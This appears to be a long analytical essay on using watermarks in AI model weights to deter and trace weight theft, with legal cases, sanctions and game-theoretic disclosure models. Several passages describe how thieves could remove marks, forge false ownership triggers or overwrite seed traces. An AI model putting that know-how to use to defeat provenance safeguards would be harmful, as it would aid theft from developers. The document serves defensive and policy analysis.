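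The commitment doesn't prove that the weights contain a mark, because outsiders can't tell whether the developer ever used the hashed key. An independent auditor can check this by visiting the developer, confirming that the key matches the commitment, running the detector on the weights in use, and making sure that it finds nothing in unrelated models. The auditor could then state publicly that the model carries a mark matching *c*, without describing the mark. The weights and the key could stay on site, though the auditor would be one more person who might leak the key.

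Audits would have to continue as the developer releases new models. In the inspection game, the defender was always tempted to stop inspecting once the thief stayed away. Marking takes much less effort than inspecting, but a developer might still skip it under time pressure or lose the mark in later training.

To show that its method works, a developer could also mark a small model and invite the public to remove the mark. Unlike SDMI, it could explain the scheme, allow plenty of time and let entrants publish their results. This would test the method but wouldn't prove that the main model carries a mark. It would also let thieves practise, especially if the developer provided a detector. They could learn how much retraining the mark survives and then apply a little more to a stolen model, although a much larger model might need a different amount.

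Giving each copy its own key would limit the damage if one key leaked or became public in a court case. Gesny and Giboulot object that many keys make tracing harder, because the owner doesn't know which key to try. Trying them all also multiplies the risk of a false match. With 10,000 keys and a one-in-a-million error rate for each, the owner would wrongly match about one innocent model in 100. At an error rate of one in a billion, which weight watermarks can reach, that falls to one in 100,000. Using one key with a different message in each copy avoids the multiplied risk, but a leak of that key would expose every copy.

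A developer can also embed several marks and disclose only some of them. It might publish the scheme for one mark, commit to a second without describing it, and have an auditor confirm both. A thief who removed the published mark would know that another remained but not how to find it. The second mark should use a different method, or the process that removed the first might remove it too. Each extra mark changes the weights further, so the developer has to check that the model still performs well.

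### Bluffing

Without proof, announcing a watermark costs almost nothing, so a developer that hasn't marked its weights can make the same claim as one that has. Suppose thieves think that 40% of developers mark their models. If every developer claims to, the claim tells thieves nothing and their belief stays at 40%. If all the developers with marks make the claim and half of the others bluff, a claim is true with probability

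*0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 57%.*

If only developers with real marks can pass an audit, a reliable audit raises the thief's belief that the model is marked to nearly 100%. The expected penalty is proportional to this belief, so it is three quarters higher with proof than with the unproven claim, which the thief only partly believes. This holds as long as the thief can't use the proof to remove the mark.

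Bluffs can also be exposed. If a supposedly marked model leaks online and its developer can't show a mark, thieves will take that developer's next claim less seriously, and perhaps other developers' claims too. The damage may be slow to appear, because outsiders can't easily tell a bluff from a real mark that someone has removed.

### False claims against innocent models

Watermarks could also let a dishonest company accuse an innocent rival of theft. A simple way is to add a mark to a copy of the rival's model and claim to be the original owner. Timestamped commitments defeat this if the rival's commitment to its own model predates the accuser's.

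*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows a way around this defence. The accuser creates triggers by slightly altering images so that image classifiers make predictable mistakes, instead of inventing arbitrary triggers. Different classifiers often make the same mistakes, so these triggers also work on models the accuser has never seen. The accuser can therefore commit to them before the innocent model exists.

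The attack succeeded against all six tested schemes when the judge used a moderate match threshold, and against five of the six at the strictest threshold. One target was Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, where about 68% of the false triggers worked, exceeding the strictest threshold for any of the five trigger schemes in that test (59%). Preparing the triggers took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train a few helper models.

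These classifiers chose among at most ten answers, whereas a language model can reply with any of thousands of words, so false triggers should be harder to find for language models. Liu and colleagues suggest two defences that would also suit language models. The judge can train several independent models and reject any set of triggers that also identifies them as stolen. Alternatively, the judge can choose the triggers and have the developer train them into the model before release. A public procedure that derives the answers at random from the key would give similar protection, because the accuser couldn't pick answers that other models were likely to give.

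Liu and colleagues leave out marks read from the weights, which they consider too easy to remove. A prior commitment should be a stronger safeguard for these marks, because an accuser who chose random signs before the innocent model existed would find only noise in its weights. The accuser could still commit to thousands of keys and later reveal only the one that happened to match. A register of commitments could prevent this by allowing only one key per model, or by requiring developers to reveal every key they had registered.

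### What Anthropic publishes about weight security

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a selection of more than 100 new security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems and a rule that a second person must approve access to model weights. Anthropic explains how the data limits work but not where it sets them, much as a developer with a public scheme explains its method but keeps the key secret. It mentions honeypots, decoy systems that attract intruders, only as an example of "deception technology", which is close to disclosing only their presence.

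Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls that protect weights. Anthropic tells readers that it removed one entire appendix and some material about the two-person rule, citing public safety in both cases, but it doesn't reveal what they contained. It also says that the controls aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use novel attacks.

Neither list of security measures includes a weight watermark. Anthropic may still use one, since the 2025 list is only a selection and the 2026 report has redactions. To a thief relying on these two reports, Anthropic would be at level 0, silence. If Anthropic does mark its weights, it could move above level 0 without describing the mark by asking the outside experts who already audit its security to confirm that the mark is there.

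## What happens to a thief whose copy is recognised

A watermark can survive in a stolen model for years without any consequences for the thief. For the thief to face any, the owner has to test the copy, and then a court, a government or the thief's customers have to act on the result. Whether either happens depends largely on what the thief does with the model.

### Four ways to use a stolen model

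A thief can publish the weights, sell access to the model through an interface, use it privately inside a company or, if the thief is a state, run it in secret. The exposure levels in the table are rough judgements.

| Use | What the owner can reach | Marks the owner can read | Exposure | Likeliest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | The weights | All kinds | Close to one | Public blame; prosecution if someone identifies the leaker |
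| Sale through an interface | Answers to questions | Triggers and marks in ordinary answers | High | Lawsuit, sanctions, lost customers |
| Private use in a company | Usually nothing | Usually none | Low | Lawsuit or prosecution after a tip-off |
| Secret use by a state | Nothing without a spy | None without a spy | Close to zero | Public naming or sanctions, if the victim's government reveals what it knows |

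A published model is the easiest to check because the owner can download the file, realign it with the original if necessary, and look for marks in the weights as well as in the answers. The probability of exposure is therefore close to one, provided the owner searches for copies. An automatic search needs a very strict test, because even with a false-positive rate of one in a million, searching a site with two million models would produce about two false matches.

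Fingerprints can help with this search. *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026), from the network company Cisco, tries two tools on Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia built on weights from Alibaba's Qwen. One compares weights, so it needs the model files. The other compares how models behave when they run, so an owner might also use it on a model sold through an interface.

Publishing a stolen copy makes it easy to recognise, but can make punishment difficult. The uploader may be anonymous, and the people who download the file took no part in the theft. Trade-secret law protects only information that isn't generally known, so publication may leave the owner with a claim against the leaker but no one else.

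A thief who sells access has to serve strangers, any of whom may work for the owner. The owner can open an account and mix its trigger questions with ordinary ones. But the seller controls the software around the model, so it can filter questions and alter replies. If the owner's only mark is in the weights, like the mark Brown and colleagues designed, the owner would need a court order or an informant to get the file. A suspicious answer or a matching fingerprint might persuade a court to order the seller to hand over the file. The seller can reduce its risk of being caught by accepting only customers it knows, but this limits its revenue.

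A stolen model used inside a company might write software or help with research, and outsiders would see only the products. GaussMark and similar tests need text that the model wrote, preferably with the prompt, and the owner is unlikely to get either. The main danger to the thief is that someone, such as an unhappy employee or a data centre technician, reveals the theft. If that risk is 1% a month, the chance of discovery is 6% after six months and 21% after two years. A frontier model loses much of its advantage within that time, so the thief could get most of the benefit before the risk became serious.

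A state thief can restrict the copy to its own computers and to staff with security clearances. The victim's intelligence services might still find out, but they may keep quiet to protect their source. Recognition then leads to no penalty unless the victim's government responds in secret.

### Two copied models in 2024

The leak of a Mistral model in January 2024 is the best-known case in which a developer has mentioned a watermark. According to VentureBeat, users suspected early on that the model was Mistral's, partly because its prompt format matched Mistral's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak, described the file as a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model, and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer.

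Mensch didn't say what kind of watermark it was, whether each customer's copy had a different one, or whether Mistral had read it from the posted file. A mark specific to that customer would explain how Mistral traced the leak. But Mistral could also have checked which customers had received that version, or the employee could have confessed. It isn't public whether the customer knew about the mark beforehand, so we can't tell from this case whether announcing it would have deterred the leak.

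No public penalty followed the leak. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to have the model removed. Mistral may have dealt with the customer in private, but a would-be leaker following the story would have seen Mensch's joking comment and no lawsuit. The model was old, and Mistral might have reacted differently if its best one had leaked.

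A few months later, an unannounced ability exposed another copied model. In May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Users noticed that its structure and code closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Beijing company ModelBest. Without publicising it, the Chinese developers had trained their model to read ancient characters on bamboo strips in Tsinghua's collection, using scans they had labelled themselves. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and it made the same kinds of mistakes. The two students apologised, and the team withdrew the model within about a week of its release.

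MiniCPM's weights were freely available, so the copiers' offence was to pass the model off as their own, not to break in and steal it. The bamboo characters worked much like a secret trigger, although the developers hadn't meant them as one. They helped to prove the copying but couldn't have deterred it, because the copiers didn't know about them. The penalty was public embarrassment, which could take effect within days because the copiers had released the model under their own names.

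### Traces of restricted chips

A more recent case concerns hardware. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported in February that a senior US official had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of training its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. US rules restrict the export of these chips to China. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips and, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, to credit the Chinese chipmaker Huawei instead.

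DeepSeek released two versions of its V4 model in April. On 12 November 2026, the researcher Will DePue reported in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that both contained traces of Blackwell chips, as did four other models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The evidence came entirely from weights the companies had published.

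*Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) explains how the method works. Before training, software fills a model with pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. In the widely used toolkit PyTorch, the arrangement of these numbers depends on how many of the chip's processing units share the work. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 such units, and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Some of the original numbers remain recognisable after training, so a researcher can search for the seed and layout that reproduce them.

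DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout. In a search that large, the best accidental match should reach about 8 standard deviations, whereas the strongest evidence for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. On an actual Blackwell chip, DePue reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost perfectly, including 445 bit for bit. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

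These results show which kind of chip generated the starting values, but they don't prove that the same chips did the training. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that the results also don't establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules. Antipov notes that Chinese developers can rent computing power in data centres abroad.

DeepSeek may not have tried to erase the traces, so the case is weak evidence that they would survive an attempt to remove them. Still, they remained after training and release, even though the company, according to the official, had a reason to hide them. The most likely explanation is that nobody there knew about them. Now that DePue has published the method, a developer can avoid leaving such traces by generating the starting values on a different chip.

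Stolen weights contain the original developer's starting values, which could serve as an accidental fingerprint if the developer has kept a record of its seed. DePue found, for example, that Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as the earlier Kimi K3, which suggests that Moonshot built one from the other. But a thief who knew the method could overwrite the rows that still show the original values, probably with little harm to the model, since training had barely changed them.

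### Penalties in court

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 defines two offences that could apply to stolen weights. *Theft of trade secrets* covers taking valuable information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. *Economic espionage* also requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine per count of trade-secret theft, and up to 15 years and $5 million per count of economic espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

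The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how far actual penalties can fall below these limits. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying confidential files three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of each offence, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

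In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Business Today (2026) reports that prosecutors had pointed to documents about adapting Google's platform to China's needs, and to Ding's application to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government. A watermark would have helped little on this point even if Ding had taken weights, because it can't show whom a thief meant to benefit.

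On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today gives the fine as $25,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts and Ding is appealing his conviction.

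The case is a reasonable guide to what an insider can expect, though a judge might treat the theft of a complete frontier model more severely. It also shows how investigators identify a person. According to the 2024 indictment, Google discovered Ding's uploads in its network records after learning that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Investigators could use a mark that recorded the server and time of a leak to decide which records to search, but they would still need the records.

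A company has more to lose, because US law allows a fine for trade-secret theft of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the company avoided. Even the maximum fine deters a company that expects to keep its gains only if the company thinks its chance of paying is above one in three. If belief, survival and exposure each have a probability of one half, the chance of recognition is one in eight, which is below that threshold.

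The owner can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A US court can order a company to stop using the stolen secret and to pay damages for the owner's losses and the company's unjust gains. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. For a company that relies on the stolen model, having to stop using it may be worse than paying the damages.

The company running the copy may not be the thief, but the owner may still have a case against it. The 2016 Act covers anyone who uses a secret that they knew, or had reason to know, was obtained improperly. A company that bought the weights in good faith could plead ignorance until the owner showed it the watermark match. If it kept using the model after that, its defence would be much weaker. An owner can therefore use a watermark against a buyer without identifying the thief.

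None of this deters a thief whom a court can't reach, such as a foreign intelligence agency, but a foreign company with US customers, offices or bank accounts has to take a judgment seriously.

### Penalties outside court

Governments can act without a trial, for example by publicly naming the companies they accuse. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, does this for distillation, not weight theft. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It says the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and describes how the companies used proxies and resold accounts to get around restrictions.

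The US government had already tried to turn other countries against the practice in April, when the State Department told its diplomats to raise it with foreign governments, as Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026) reported. Naming the companies hasn't stopped them from releasing models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1-Pro in November, two months after the advisory. The main penalty may come later, if customers or other governments avoid the named companies.

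A watermark could make such an accusation more convincing, because the owner could let outsiders check the match. But the owner would have to reveal the key, or at least some trigger questions, and other thieves could then look for the same mark in their own copies. Revealing a key would do less harm if the owner had several. The owner could also show the evidence only to a court or a trusted auditor, but the public would then have to trust their finding.

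Sanctions harm their targets more than a public accusation does. On 19 October 2026, seven weeks after Ding's sentencing, the State Department sanctioned his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that it also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had bought a stake in Zhisuan, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. According to *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, the restrictions on MiraclePlus's investment funds freeze their property under US jurisdiction and bar almost all transactions with them, including bank transfers, currency exchange and new American investment.

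The State Department said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets. Under that wording, a company that knowingly ran stolen weights might face sanctions even if someone else had stolen them. The sanctions on MiraclePlus also give investors a reason to ask where a start-up got its technology. But a fund with no American partners and no dollar business has little to fear from them.

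The US government can use the same Act against people beyond the reach of its courts. In February 2026 the State Department used it against the Russian national Sergey Zelenyuk and two companies, one of them in the United Arab Emirates, over trade secrets stolen from an American company. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes this as the first action under the Act.

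Export controls could be a heavier penalty for an AI company, since it needs advanced chips to run a stolen model and to train the next one. The US Commerce Department can put a company on a list so that many exports to it require a licence. CyberScoop reported one round of listings meant to keep powerful computers from the Chinese military. A government could use the same tool against a company caught with stolen weights.

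The threat is weaker if the company is already under restrictions. The expected penalty includes only what the thief would lose because of the match, and a company that can't legally import the best chips has no import licence to lose. It may still rent those chips abroad, and losing that access could hurt. But if it expects the US government to end that access anyway, a watermark adds little deterrence.

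Punishment can also provoke retaliation. The day after the sanctions, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" in reply and denied that the country's achievements in AI had anything to do with stolen trade secrets. A government that fears retaliation against its companies in China may punish the theft less severely or not at all, and a thief who foresees this will expect a smaller penalty.

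Customers may leave before any government acts. Large businesses have legal departments that worry about using stolen property, and a court order could shut down a service they depend on. It is hard to predict how many would leave, especially if the stolen model is cheaper than the original. The threat applies mainly to a thief who sells access, because a company or state that uses the copy privately has no customers for it.

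### When nobody is sure who stole the model

The mark identifies the model, and perhaps the server or customer that had the copy, but a government usually wants to know who took it before it retaliates. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, 2020) analyses this problem with cyberattacks in mind. In its model, several potential attackers each know how much they would gain from an attack. The victim receives a signal that may point to the right attacker, point to the wrong one or miss the attack. The victim wants to punish only the guilty, so it retaliates only if its suspicion is strong enough.

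The attackers affect one another through these suspicions. Suppose that companies A and B might each steal a model, and that the evidence points to the right one 80% of the time. (This example and the two below use invented numbers.) If A steals at rate *a* and B at rate *b*, evidence against A is correct with probability

*0.8a / (0.8a + 0.2b).*

The chance that A is the thief is 80% if both steal equally often, but only 57% if B steals three times as often as A. A government that wants to be 75% sure would then leave A alone, which gives A more reason to steal. In Baliga and colleagues' model, too, each attacker becomes more likely to attack when another does. They still prove that the model has only one equilibrium, so they can work out how better evidence affects the number of attacks.

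Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does detecting more attacks without making the attackers harder to identify. Even missing an attack is better for deterrence than blaming the wrong party for it, because a false lead shifts suspicion away from the guilty.

Detecting more thefts can backfire, however, if the thieves in the new cases are hard to identify. Suppose a government knows of ten thefts that seem to be A's work, and A in fact committed eight of them. The government is 80% sure in each case, which is enough for it to punish A. A new watermark then reveals ten more thefts that also seem to be A's work, but A committed only five of these. If the government can't tell the stronger cases from the weaker ones, it is now only 65% sure in each case, because A is guilty in 13 out of 20, and it no longer punishes A for any of them.

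A watermark that is identical in every copy carries this risk because it reveals thefts without helping to identify a suspect. Putting a different message in each copy reduces the risk by narrowing down where the leak began. Recording how each theft was discovered also helps, so that weak cases don't cast doubt on strong ones.

Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. Suppose that 80% of the companies found running a stolen model stole it, and that the rest bought it innocently. A government that requires 75% certainty of guilt sanctions them all. It then starts investigating each company, and finds proof against half of the thieves and none of the innocent buyers. Only 67% of the remaining companies are thieves, so the government spares all of the remaining companies. A thief's chance of being sanctioned has fallen from 100% to 50%.

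The innocent buyers are better off, which may well justify the change, but theft has become more attractive. There were four thieves for every innocent buyer. If there are six, three of the six will escape proof, and thieves will again make up 75% of the unproven cases. Theft can therefore grow by half before the government has reason to resume sanctioning unproven cases.

Baliga and colleagues find that a victim deters more attacks if it can commit in advance to how it will respond to each signal. Without that commitment, the victim decides only after the theft, when punishment can no longer prevent it, so it weighs just the strength of its case and the downsides of retaliating. A victim that commits beforehand also considers the thefts that a tougher policy would prevent. But the best policy is tougher only in some cases, because a company that expects to be punished even when someone else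 is the thief has less reason not to steal.

A developer can't easily commit to punishing a thief because it controls the watermark, while a government controls most of the heavier penalties. The developer can promise to mark every model and to sue whoever runs a copy, but it can't promise sanctions. Even a law that allows sanctions is only a weak promise that they will be used. The Act behind the October sanctions came into force in January 2023, and the US government first used it three years later.

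## The thief's calculation at four levels of disclosure

Unlike the pruning game of Huang and colleagues, the model below starts before the theft, when the thief is deciding whether to steal and can foresee having to deal with a watermark. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from a published study. It can show which quantities matter and where the answer changes, but it can't predict how many thefts an announcement would prevent.

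### One thief and one model

The thief gains *G* = 100 from the copy. This is what the copy is worth beyond what distillation would have given, minus the cost of breaking in. Once they have it, the thief can leave the mark alone or try to remove it. Leaving it means an expected penalty of

*b × e × r₀ × S,*

where *b* is belief, *e* is exposure, *r₀* is survival when nobody attacks the mark, and *S* is the penalty. An attempt at removal costs *k* in money and lost performance but lowers survival to *r₁*, so the total is

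*k + b × e × r₁ × S.*

The thief picks whichever is smaller. That amount is the *burden* of the watermark, and the thief steals if it is below 100.

Suppose that exposure is 0.5, the penalty is 500 and the mark survives ordinary handling 90% of the time. The cost and success of removal depend on what the thief knows:

- Blind removal costs 30, and the mark still survives 60% of the time.
- With the scheme known, removal costs 10 and survival falls to 20%.
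- With a detector as well, removal costs 10 and survival falls to 2%, because the thief can check the result.

If the developer says nothing, the thief estimates a 20% chance that the weights are watermarked. At the other three levels of disclosure, the thief is certain that they are.

| Disclosure | Leave the mark | Remove the mark | Burden | Does the thief steal? | Chance of recognition if theft happens anyway |
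|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 45 | 60 | 45 | Yes | 45% |
| Presence only | 225 | 180 | 180 | No | 30% |
| Public scheme | 225 | 60 | 60 | Yes | 10% |
| Public detector | 225 | 15 | 15 | Yes | 1% |

Under silence, a 20% chance of a mark doesn't justify spending 30 on removal, so the thief takes the risk. An announcement makes the threat five times as large. Removing the mark is then better than risking detection, but blind removal is so expensive and unreliable that theft is no longer profitable. Publishing the scheme makes removal easy enough that theft is profitable again. With a public detector, the burden on the thief is a third of what it was under silence, so the developer is worse off than if it had said nothing.

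### How sure the thief has to be

An announcement can deter a thief who only half believes it. Under presence only, the burden is 30 + 150*b* once removal is the less burdensome option, and it reaches the deterrence threshold of 100 at a belief of about 47%. In the earlier example of bluffing, half of the developers without marks claimed to have one, so a claim was true 57% of the time. At that belief the burden is 116, and the thief is still deterred. If every developer makes the claim, belief stays at 40%, the burden is 90 and the thief steals.

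A developer that says nothing also deters theft if thieves are suspicious enough. When they believe there is a 0.5 probability that the weights are watermarked, the burden is 105. If watermarking became standard practice, thieves might reach that belief on their own, and an announcement would add little deterrence.

An unconvincing announcement can prompt the thief to attack the mark without deterring the theft. When the thief's belief exceeds 0.4, they do better by removing the mark than by leaving it, but theft remains worthwhile until belief reaches 0.47. An announcement that raised belief from 0.2 to 0.45 would therefore lead the thief to attack a mark they would otherwise have ignored, and they would still steal the model. The range of beliefs where this happens is narrow for this thief, but for one who gains 170 from the copy, it runs from 0.4 to 0.93.

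### How strong the mark and the penalty have to be

Disclosing only the mark's presence works better here than publishing the scheme because hiding the scheme makes removal harder. Otherwise, the burden would be 60 at both levels. Secrecy probably doesn't make many trigger marks harder to remove, since the MEraser attack erased three of them without information about how they worked. At a removal cost of 30, a hidden mark has to survive such blind attacks at least 28% of the time to deter this thief.

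A developer could publish its watermarking method and still deter the thief if the watermark has at least a 36% chance of surviving an informed attack, because 10 + 250 × 0.36 = 100.

The burden on the thief doesn't depend only on *r₁* and *k*. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* argues that theft is economically pointless if defeating the mark costs as much as training an equivalent model. That holds only if the thief can't accept leaving the mark in place. Under silence, even an indestructible mark imposes a burden of at most 50, because the thief doubts that it exists.

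The assumed penalty, *S* = 500, is high. It is five times the thief's gain, whereas the largest US fine for a company is usually three times the value of the stolen secret, and *S* must also be discounted for the chance that nobody acts on a match. With the other numbers unchanged, theft stops being worthwhile at a penalty of about 233 under presence only, 900 with a public scheme, 1,167 under silence and 9,000 with a public detector.

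### Thieves who can hide the copy

A state that runs the model in secret might face an exposure of only 0.02. Leaving the mark in place then costs it at most 0.02 × 0.9 × 500 = 9, even if it is certain the mark exists. The burden therefore can't exceed 9 at any level of disclosure, and the state wouldn't remove the mark, since the easiest removal costs 10.

A thief who plans to publish the weights has an exposure close to one. Their burden is 90 under silence, 330 under presence only, 110 with a public scheme and 20 with a public detector. A public scheme is therefore enough to deter this thief, but not the more careful thief in the table.

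Thieves can also choose how much to expose themselves. Suppose the thief in the table could use the copy privately, which would be worth 40 instead of 100 but would cut exposure to 0.05. Under silence, selling access is better, with a net gain of 55 against 35.5 for private use. Under presence only, selling makes a loss but private use still yields 40 − 22.5 = 17.5, so the thief steals the model and uses it privately. The announcement protects the developer's market and cuts the thief's profit by about two thirds, but it would prevent the theft only if private use were worth less than 22.5.

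### Thefts prevented and thefts recognised

The last column of the table applies when the mark is present and the thief steals anyway, perhaps because the copy is worth more than 180 to them. In that case, each further disclosure makes recognition less likely. A developer that mainly wants to learn where its weights went, or to win in court, would choose silence.

How much this matters depends on how many thieves the announcement deters. Suppose there are 1,000 potential thieves who differ only in what they would gain from the theft, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 200.

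| Disclosure | Thefts | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 775 | 349 | 426 |
| Presence only | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Public scheme | 700 | 70 | 630 |
| Public detector | 925 | 9 | 916 |

Disclosing only the watermark's presence leads to far fewer recognitions than silence because there are far fewer thefts. The choice between silence and a public scheme is harder. Compared with silence, publishing the scheme prevents 75 thefts but results in 279 fewer recognitions.

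If most of the likely thieves are secretive states, no level of disclosure prevents much theft. The developer then has little reason to give up evidence that might help it after a leak.

### What publishing a mixed strategy means for a watermark

At Los Angeles airport, the police could let attackers learn the odds of meeting a checkpoint because the day's roster stayed secret. A watermark's key corresponds to the roster, and the scheme, which includes the rule for drawing the key at random, corresponds to the published odds. To commit in the Stackelberg sense, a developer would publish the scheme, or the share of its copies that carry a mark, and keep the key secret. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, similarly think audits should work even when the method is public, as cryptographic algorithms do.

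The theory does not support publishing everything. A public detector lets attackers check whether a stolen model would be detected. In the inspection game, the thief used the same kind of information to steal on days without an inspection.

Publishing the scheme does worse than presence-only disclosure, but this doesn't contradict the theorem that commitment never hurts. The theorem compares a public plan with a secret one when the attacker already knows every method available to the defender. In the disclosure model, the thief doesn't know the method, which makes removal more expensive. Guo and colleagues found that a defender may do better to hide this sort of private knowledge.

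A developer with several good schemes could come closer to what the airport police did by publishing all of them, announcing that it picks one at random for each model, and hiding the choice. Suppose there are six schemes, each needing its own removal treatment at a cost of 10. Treating the copy for only some of them leaves too high a chance of missing the right one, so the thief does best to treat it for all six. That costs 60, plus an expected penalty of 50, for a total of 110. The thief stays away, even though every method is public and none would deter theft if used alone. This works only if the schemes don't share a weakness. If one treatment damaged all six, the total would drop back to 60.

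The same reasoning applies to which models carry a mark. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares telling drivers where traffic police are with keeping their locations secret. When police are few, it is better to tell drivers, which at least stops speeding on those roads. When police are plentiful, or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding, secrecy makes drivers obey the law everywhere.

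With the numbers above, if a developer marks two of its ten models and discloses how many it marked but not which, the burden on each model is 45, which deters nobody. Naming the two protects them but leaves the other eight unprotected. If the developer marks five and keeps the choice secret, the burden on each model rises to 105, which protects all ten, while naming the five would protect only those. But since marking a model takes few resources, the obvious choice is to mark all ten and announce it.

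### Committing to the mark or to the response

A developer can make two promises, to mark its weights and to pursue whoever is caught with a copy. In the inspection game, the gain from commitment was slightly more than the cost of one inspection, and it approached zero as inspections became cheaper. Brown and colleagues judged watermarking the most promising of the three defences they studied, partly because it is cheap. A developer that can mark its weights for almost nothing has little reason not to, so it gains little by promising to. In the model, the burden jumps from 45 to 180 because thieves are told something they didn't know.

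Suppose that pursuing a thief costs the developer 40 in legal fees and lost business and brings back 25 in damages. Once the theft has happened, the developer would rather drop the case. A thief who foresees this expects no penalty, so the burden is zero however well the mark works. If the developer can bind itself to pursue at least 47% of the thefts it recognises, the burden under presence rises to just over 100 and the thief stays away. The developer then has nobody to pursue, so keeping the promise costs nothing. If the promise fails to deter theft, the developer loses 15 on each case it pursues.

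*Audit Games* has the closest standard model to this. Its example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patient records without permission. The hospital chooses how often to audit each kind of record, and it also sets a fine *x*. If *p* is the chance of an audit, a snooping employee gets, on average,

*p × (payoff if audited − x) + (1 − p) × payoff if not audited.*

For a watermark, *p* corresponds to survival multiplied by exposure, and *x* to the penalty. Harsher fines harm the hospital even if nobody breaks the rules, because fear makes the staff less productive. In *Designing the Game to Play* (2018), a defender can likewise change the payoffs before the security game begins. A developer that can't make its mark much harder to remove might still gain by making the penalty heavier or more certain.

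The two promises also differ in how their costs grow with the number of thieves. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) notes that in security games the cost of inspection doesn't rise with the number of attackers. The same is true of marking, since one mark works against any number of thieves, but each thief requires a new lawsuit. A promise to sue everyone therefore becomes harder to believe if theft is common.

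### Which responses to promise

Baliga and colleagues found that the best commitment can include punishing less often in some cases. In one of their examples, the victim sees either weak or strong evidence of an attack. Without commitment, it retaliates half the time after either kind. The best commitment is to retaliate three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence, which stops the attackers with least to gain. A developer could similarly promise to act on every keyed match and ignore vague similarities.

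Baliga and colleagues also advise aiming extra threats at the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. For weight theft, that would mean companies with foreign customers and bank accounts, not intelligence agencies.

Armed forces can commit to a response by authorizing commanders to carry it out without further approval. A developer might commit to suing by handing its claims in advance to an outside body that profits from lawsuits. Police sometimes just tell offenders what to expect. Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) cite Boston's Operation Ceasefire, in which officers warned youth gangs that they would use every legal means to punish members collectively.

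The US government has moved towards announcing a response to distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that would require the government to assess distillation attacks, publicly list the culprits and authorise sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on 22 April 2026, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is weaker than its title suggests. The State Department must publish the list, and officials must vote on whether to restrict exports to the attackers, but the president "may" freeze their assets and doesn't have to. The bill also defines an attack in terms of querying a model, so copying weights from a server probably falls outside the definition, even though the opening findings mention weights. Treasury Secretary Scott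 Bessent said in July, as quoted by Lawfare, that sanctions and export listings "will be on the table", which likewise leaves the government free to do nothing.

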